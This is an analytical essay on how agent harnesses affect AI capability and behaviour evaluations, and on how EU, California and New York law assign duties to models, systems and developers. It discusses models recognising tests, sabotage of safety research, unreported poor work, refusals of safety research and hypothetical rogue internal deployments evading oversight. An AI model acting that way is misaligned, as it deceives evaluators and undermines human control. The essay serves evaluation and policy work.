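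METR could not rule out a better harness, so in effect it argued that none was likely to do better by enough to matter. An aggressive extrapolation of the trend gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the two dangers it was studying, because agents did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. This margin is similar to the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023.

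### Less room for error in 2026

A safety argument that relies on a wide margin weakens as models approach the danger threshold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were progressing rapidly in the skills that matter for AI research. An evaluator could hardly repeat the reasoning of November 2025 unchanged. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report cites a recent trend in which time horizons doubled every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to almost 22 hours in a year, past the 20 hours that METR had considered too short to be dangerous. A harness that doubles a model's horizon is then equivalent to four months of progress, so an error that was harmless when the margin was wide could change a decision.

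Long time horizons have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its older set of tasks in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 took humans eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. If a better harness multiplies the horizon by a given factor, that may be a much larger improvement at one point on the scale than at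 another.

The November update also included work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may reflect real weaknesses, but they may also reflect weak elicitation. METR tunes a harness by watching which changes turn failures into successes, and this is slow when a person has to read every result. Evaluators should probably expect looser lower bounds on tasks that are hard to score.

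### Behaviour tests need the deployed harness

A test of behaviour measures how often an agent does something its developer or user would object to, such as deleting files it was told to keep or doing a job badly without saying so. The evaluator needs the rate for one model and harness on the tasks they will be given, not the highest rate across all harnesses, and can estimate it from a sample. If the agent does nothing objectionable in n independent attempts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean attempts put it below about 1%. An agent that runs 100,000 times a day could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the sample, run with the same harness.

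In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They began with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. That second model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs. To make the harness more realistic, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and rebuilt its tools, instructions and context management inside the test.

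To check the imitation against real use, they took records of their colleagues using Claude Code and reran summaries of those tasks in the imitation. When asked which of two records came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri as more test-like than the imitation 74% of the time. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use. A faithful harness removes clues in the tools and replies, but it cannot remove the clue that the task itself is odd.

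Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The result is more informative for the Claude models than for GPT-5, since the harness imitated a product built around Claude. The models may also have recognised the test, which would weaken the result. Without private reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. The problem seems to be growing. METR's *Notes* summarises a comparison of 19 behaviour tests with 36 capability tests, published in November 2026, in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looked fake. A behaviour test in a generic harness therefore risks measuring how a model acts when it suspects a test.

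However, Starace describes a study by Gringras in which the harness had only a small effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. The study included 62,808 observations of six models in four deployment configurations. If this holds generally, behaviour results carry over between harnesses better than capability scores do. But changing an agent's harness often changes the format in which the model receives its task, so it is hard to keep the format constant. An average over many test items is also weak evidence about rare failures on long jobs.

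### Passing one test does not settle the other

An agent can look harmless on a capability test and still behave badly. For example, a model might fail every task in a test of dangerous skills, and so fall far below any capability threshold, while the coding product built on it sometimes deletes a customer's files because it misidentified a folder.

A product may require a person to approve each command and may block network access, and a behaviour test of that product may find nothing wrong over thousands of runs. That result is partly due to the controls. Without them, the same model might do things that it had no chance to do in the test, and a customer who switches off the approval step is running a combination of model and harness that nobody tested.

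A model's behaviour can also distort its capability score. In the British tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Those refusals are a finding for someone studying behaviour, but a capability test would count them as failures, and a reader might conclude that the models were unable to help rather than unwilling.

Judging how dangerous an agent is usually takes evidence of both what it can do and how it behaves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A capability test could support only the claim about ability.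 The claim about motive needs evidence of how the models behave. Whether anyone would notice a rogue deployment depends on the monitoring, which is mostly harness code.

### When a changed harness calls for a new test

Products like Codex and Claude Code change far more often than the weights inside them, and no evaluator can repeat weeks of testing for every release. For capability, evaluators should check whether the new harness can do something that theirs could not. If METR tested a model with a good memory system and the product later switches to a worse one, the old lower bound on capability still holds, but it may be too low if the product adds a tool that no tested harness had.

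Behaviour test results go out of date faster because a change to permissions, instructions or compaction alters what the model reads or what it may do. After such a change, evaluators should rerun at least part of the behaviour test. They can usually postpone retesting after a logging change that the model never sees, unless the safety case depends on someone reading the logs.

Developers' policies have used different triggers for reassessing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) applied again to an existing model if a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature or the release of its weights, meant that earlier findings no longer reasonably applied. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Google DeepMind's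 Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) instead aimed to equip models with suitable scaffolding during testing, so that the results would also reflect systems people were likely to build. The companies revise these policies regularly.

A rule that requires testing after significant changes works better when combined with one based on elapsed progress. The first can catch a sudden jump, but somebody at the company has to decide what is significant, and twenty small updates may each fall below the threshold. The second catches the combined effect of those updates but can detect a sudden jump months late. A developer could also run a short, fixed set of tasks on every harness release and order a full test if the results change. METR did something comparable when it changed its testing infrastructure in January 2026, and found that the change explained only a small share of the difference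 between old and new estimates.

### Closed models and downloadable weights

The developer of a closed model decides which features a harness can use. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's interface had no setting for generating several replies to one request, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action. Souly and colleagues could read the full private reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. Outside customers face similar restrictions, so an evaluator concerned with customers' use of the model can leave out harnesses that the interface doesn't support. The developer can also monitor for problems, withdraw a setting and test again.

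Those restrictions do not apply to the developer's own staff. METR points out that the dangers it studies can arise inside the company that made a model, before the model is public. To assess these dangers, the evaluator should test the best internal harness with the internal settings, or at least get a statement about them.

Once a model's weights are released, they can't be recalled, and anyone can write a new harness for them. The evaluator also has to consider further training, because changing a model can take little work. With Hugging Face's pi adapter, for example, a short training run added about 25 points on a set of software problems. Evaluators therefore need to bound the maximum of J(θ + Δ, h) over any change Δ to the weights that an outsider could afford to make and any harness h, including those written years later. No test can cover harnesses that don't exist yet, so the safety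 margin has to be larger than for a closed model with the same score. This is a reason to test more before releasing weights, while the developer can still decide against it.

### How many pairs to test

If one full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, testing a model in eight harnesses takes 8,000, and testing ten models that way takes 80,000. Few evaluators can do that many runs before each release, but they can avoid most of them by screening the harnesses first. Running a model once on each of 45 tasks in all eight harnesses takes 360 runs, and a full evaluation in the most promising harness brings the total to 1,360 per model.

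Liu and Han calculate that a screen this small will miss a true gap of 13 points about half the time. On the same assumptions, it would detect a gap of 28 points about 99% of the time, and large gaps are the most likely to overturn a safety decision. The harnesses in the screen should differ in kind, because three versions of a plain loop will probably have the same blind spot. A plain loop, a planning harness, the native product and a harness with good memory are more likely to fail in different places.

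How far to go beyond that depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how much harm a mistake would cause. If testing another harness costs $50,000 and has a 2% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise go unnoticed, the test is worth running when the discovery would prevent more than $2.5 million of harm on average. For a weak model far below the threshold, the chance may be close to zero, and one or two harnesses are enough. For a leading model whose score is already within 30 points of a threshold for catastrophic harm, evaluators should run many more tests than they usually do now. Behaviour tests should instead focus mostly on the few harnesses with the most users or the widest permissions, because a model's behaviour in a harness nobody deploys has no practical effect.

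## What the law regulates: the model, the system or the developer

Legislators have to specify in advance what legal duties attach to, while evaluators can decide case by case which models and harnesses to test together. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. California and New York instead define the most advanced models by the computation used to train them, and place the duties on the companies that trained them. None of the three laws has a separate category for harnesses.

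### Models and systems in the EU

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Recital 97, in the explanatory text before the articles, treats an interface as a component of the system. Under these definitions, the weights are the model, and most of a harness belongs to the system.

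The provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

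The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents under its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models, rather than as a separate category. An agent is itself a system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so both sets of rules apply. Since August 2026, agents that deal with people or generate content have had to meet the transparency rules for systems. An agent that counts as high-risk will face further safety requirements from December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

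A company that sells a coding agent built on its own model therefore has duties for both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that a company places its model on the market when it sells a system containing it. If one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, the first owes the duties for the model and the second owes those for the system. The one-system view gets little support here, because EU law treats the pair as two objects however closely the developer trained them together. (The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.)

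### Where the harness counts towards the model

The division is less strict when the Commission decides which models carry systemic risk. It can designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Point (e) of that annex covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission notes that these can be decisive. A model gets its tools from a harness, so the same weights might meet the criterion in Codex but not in a plain chat window. The Commission's guidelines do not specify which harness to assume.

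A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it passed the threshold for training computation. The European Commission strongly advises these providers to describe anything that affects the model's capabilities, including expected tool use and context length, but it will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. A harness that blocks network access therefore cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk category, though a harness that adds tools may help to put it there. This difference is reasonable because the same weights may later run in a harness without the safeguards.

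Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems. But recital (b) of the chapter extends the assessment to the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them.

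Measure 1.2 turns this into a procedure. A company that signs the code runs light evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it defines and justifies in advance. It can base these on time or training computation, but also on "inference compute, and/or affordances", meaning the computation a model uses while it works and what its surroundings allow it to do, such as calling tools. If the results are worrying, the company must assess the model more thoroughly. It must also assess the model fully before release, and again under the conditions in Measure 7.6, which include a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as access to more tools. Measure 1.3 requires the company to review its safety framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance because a model's capabilities have materially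 changed. For agentic use, the European Commission points to Measure 5.1 and Appendices 1.3.1, 1.3.3 and 3.2.

The code thus still applies its duties to the model, but requires companies to consider the harnesses it is likely to run in. The code's weakness is that companies choose the triggers for light evaluations and are the first to judge whether a change is material. A company that used only time and training computation as triggers, and judged that a new harness was not a material change, could switch harnesses without an evaluation.

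### How the EU counts training computation

Under Article 51(2), a model presumably carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For many large language models, the European Commission suggests the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is over the line. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

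The count covers the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. WHALE, for example, discards a task's attempts if all eight fail, and the computation behind those attempts would presumably count. The count leaves out evaluations, reward models and experiments that only teach the researchers something. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the computation that trained the large model doesn't count either.

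The formula doesn't include the harness, so C stays the same when engineers rewrite a harness by hand, however much the agent improves. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 improved greatly on CORE-Bench because of a change of harness, with no further training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one agent design had a compute-equivalent gain above 10 on short programming problems. With a gain of exactly 10, the model in the example would do as well on that test as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but its count toward the legal threshold would still be 2.4 × 10²⁵. The gain could be much smaller on other tasks.

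Automated harness search, as in WHALE, is harder to classify. The guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they don't list harness search as either included or exempt. A company could plausibly argue that a search run after training ends improved the agent without changing the model. In joint optimisation, however, the new harness produces the rollouts that train the next version of the weights, so the search does contribute to the model.

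### When a modified model becomes someone else's

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. It remains the same model whatever changes the provider later makes to the weights, before or after release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model under this rule. Versions that behave quite differently can therefore legally count as one model.

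Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original training computation, which is 8 × 10²⁴ operations for the model in the example. A company that exceeds this threshold takes on a provider's duties, but has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the company also has to assess and reduce the risks of the new one.

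If the modifier does not know how much computation was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The modifier in the example would then reach the limit with less than half as much training. A developer that keeps its training computation secret may therefore subject its customers to a stricter limit.

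The one-third rule is a poor measure of changes to an agent. The training run behind Hugging Face's pi adapter greatly improved the agent, but nobody would expect so short a run to approach a third of the computation used to train the base model. Rewriting a harness uses no training computation. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It chose computation partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. That is an advantage over a capability test whose result depends on the harness.

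### Capable models below the threshold

Training computation used to be a better guide to capability. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, pre-training once made up 90 to 99% of a model's training computation, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also improve models by using synthetic data, teaching small models with large ones and training models to reason. Epoch AI argues that regulations often fail to count these methods.

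Anthropic's chief science officer has since disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. A reply in the thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the
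 disclosure covers only "most" models.

These models may still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but California and New York both set theirs at 10²⁶. If Anthropic counts operations the way both states' laws require, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" in either state, and the duties that come with releasing a frontier model did not apply to them.

One possible replacement for computation is pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss. Loss captures gains from better pre-training algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement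 learning or the harness. Two developers could therefore start from pre-trained models with the same loss and build agents of very different ability.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This definition is close to the EU's definition of a system. Read alone, it could cover a whole agent, including its harness.

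The rest of the bill, SB 53, better fits a reading of "model" as the weights alone. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. To "deploy" such a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

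A company that trains a frontier model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer, which must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments in each report. It must assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Much of a company's oversight of its own agents runs in harnesses, so this requirement indirectly regulates some harness code.

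The current version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions of a model, a frontier model and deployment as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced New York's computation test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The two laws still differ in several duties.

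| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing the incident, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it happened |
| Report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts |
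| Filing to operate in the state | Not required by SB 53 | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

The incident deadlines apply to all frontier developers, while the summaries and the New York filing apply only to large ones. New York also charges large developers for the cost of administering the law.

Both states require a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. Neither law sets a numerical threshold or mentions harness changes. Two companies could make the same change to their agents and have to make different disclosures because their frameworks differ. This discretion lets a company include harness changes without waiting for the legislature, but it also lets a company that is reluctant to publish reports leave them out.

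Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that the state's Department of Technology must advise on refining the law's scope as technology advances. Kaplan's disclosure is an obvious place for the department to start.

### Regulating the company

The revenue test is a step towards entity-based regulation, in which duties apply to a company rather than to each model it releases. Such regulation might cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and require them to manage the risks of all their development, including unreleased weights, internal agents, harnesses and security. The two state laws partly follow this approach. They cover a company only if it trains a frontier model, and its revenue then determines the extent of its duties. A high-revenue company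 whose models were all trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under either law.

Regulating the developer is attractive for agents because nobody has to decide whether a change created a new model. If a company knows that its new harness makes an agent much more dangerous, it has to act, whether the change was in the weights or in the code. Regulators could also look at combinations of model and harness that never reach customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. One of them, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would place outside evaluators in AI companies with access like an employee's. They could test the harnesses a company uses internally, which outside testers often cannot see.

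The best objection is that a company's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its products are. A small company can download capable weights, train them a little and put them in a much better harness. It may spend far too little to be covered by the law, while a big company with harmless products has to comply. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Lowering the spending threshold would cover more of these companies, but also many that only make ordinary software.

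Supporters can reply that training the most capable models from scratch remains expensive, so most new dangers will appear first at a few large companies. This is a good argument for regulating those companies mainly through entity rules. But once the weights are public, the original developer cannot supervise what other people do with them, so some duties would still have to attach to the weights or the finished agent.

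### Three releases under each set of rules

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue above $500 million sells a coding agent in the EU, California and New York, and has signed the EU's code of practice. It trained the weights with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is over every threshold. In the developer's tests, the agent solves 35% of a set of dangerous tasks, below the 50% that the developer regards as the danger line.

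In the first release, the developer puts new weights in the old harness. It makes them by training the existing weights with another 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, this is still the same model. The developer has to update its documentation and continue to assess the risks. If it chose training computation as a trigger, the extra training may also require a light evaluation. If the training materially changes what the model can do, the code requires a full assessment. A new pre-training run would have produced a new model, and the developer would have had to submit a new notification and, before release, finish a full risk assessment. A small network trained on the old model's outputs is harder to classify. The Commission mentions this technique, distillation, as one reason why it is difficult to say where a model begins and ends, but offers no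 separate test for it.

In California and New York, the developer must publish a new report if the new weights are a substantially modified version of the old ones. The extra training is about 7% of the original amount, and neither statute specifies whether that is substantial, so the developer has to use its own framework to decide. Because it is a large developer, the report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

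For the second release, the developer keeps the old weights and ships a new harness with better memory and more tools. The agent now solves 55% of the dangerous tasks, which is past the danger line. The count of training operations has not changed, and EU law still treats the model as the same one. The developer still has to assess systemic risk continuously, and it could easily foresee the effect of a harness it wrote itself. Under the code, it almost certainly has to do a new full assessment too, because tools that help take the agent past the danger line are a material change in the model's affordances. The rules for systems also apply to the agent, but they deal mainly with how people use it rather than whether its score on dangerous tasks has risen.

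The state laws are least clear about this release. On the narrow reading, the frontier model is only the weights, which haven't changed, so the developer doesn't have to make a new report. On the broad reading, the "machine-based system" includes the harness, and a change that takes the agent past the danger line is surely substantial. The narrow reading fits the laws better because they measure a model by its training and describe other software as something to combine with it. But it allows a large increase in danger without requiring a new report.

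Other duties may partly fill that gap. A large developer must follow its own framework, which may require it to assess a major new product. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, so the new harness could appear in those summaries if employees use it. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that repeats after the release that the agent remains below the danger line would probably break that rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Neither law makes clear whether leaving the old report online counts as repeating the statement.

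An entity-based law would treat the first two releases alike. The developer would have to manage the risk in both cases, and the regulator could ask for the developer's test results without first deciding what counts as the model.

In the third release, a small company downloads the developer's weights and tunes them together with its own harness. It uses 2 × 10²³ operations to change the weights, and the resulting agent solves 70% of the dangerous tasks. The EU's one-third threshold for these weights is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 250 times what the company used. Under that threshold, the company provides only a system, and the original developer remains the provider of the model.

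The Commission's texts leave some doubt about this. In the guidelines, computation is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model, and a jump from 35% to 70% looks significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, stating that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. A court might also have to decide how much of the jump came from the weights, since the guidelines concern changes to the model. If the weights and the harness interact, that share has no unique value. A test could instead measure how the small company's tuned weights perform in an ordinary harness.

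If the small company had tuned the weights on the original developer's servers, it would be less clear who had modified them. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment, and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. With the weights on its servers, the original developer could more easily test the tuned model, though it might still never see the harness.

The EU's division of duties fits joint optimisation badly. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of larger modifications, which suggests that the provider should foresee the risks of smaller ones. The small company's changes took little compute, but the original provider had no way to test the resulting combination. The small company could have tested it, but has no duty under the model rules to assess systemic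 risk.

In the two states, the small company probably has no obligations. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold, and this company used far less. Both laws include "the original training run" when they count a model's operations, but the company could argue that the original run belongs to someone else. If the phrase covered another company's run, anyone who lightly fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer, which seems to conflict with the requirement that the person used the computation. An entity-based law would not cover the company either, unless the law's threshold were very low.

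Suppose the tuned agent then carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and causes more than $1 billion in damage. The original developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models, but the laws do not specify whether heavily tuned weights are still its model. The developer could argue that the other company's software caused the harm, but that defence fails if the weights materially contributed, which they may have done even if the harness was equally necessary. The developer also can't report the attack until it learns of it. The small company will probably know first, and both states let members of the public report incidents, but neither requires the company to do so.
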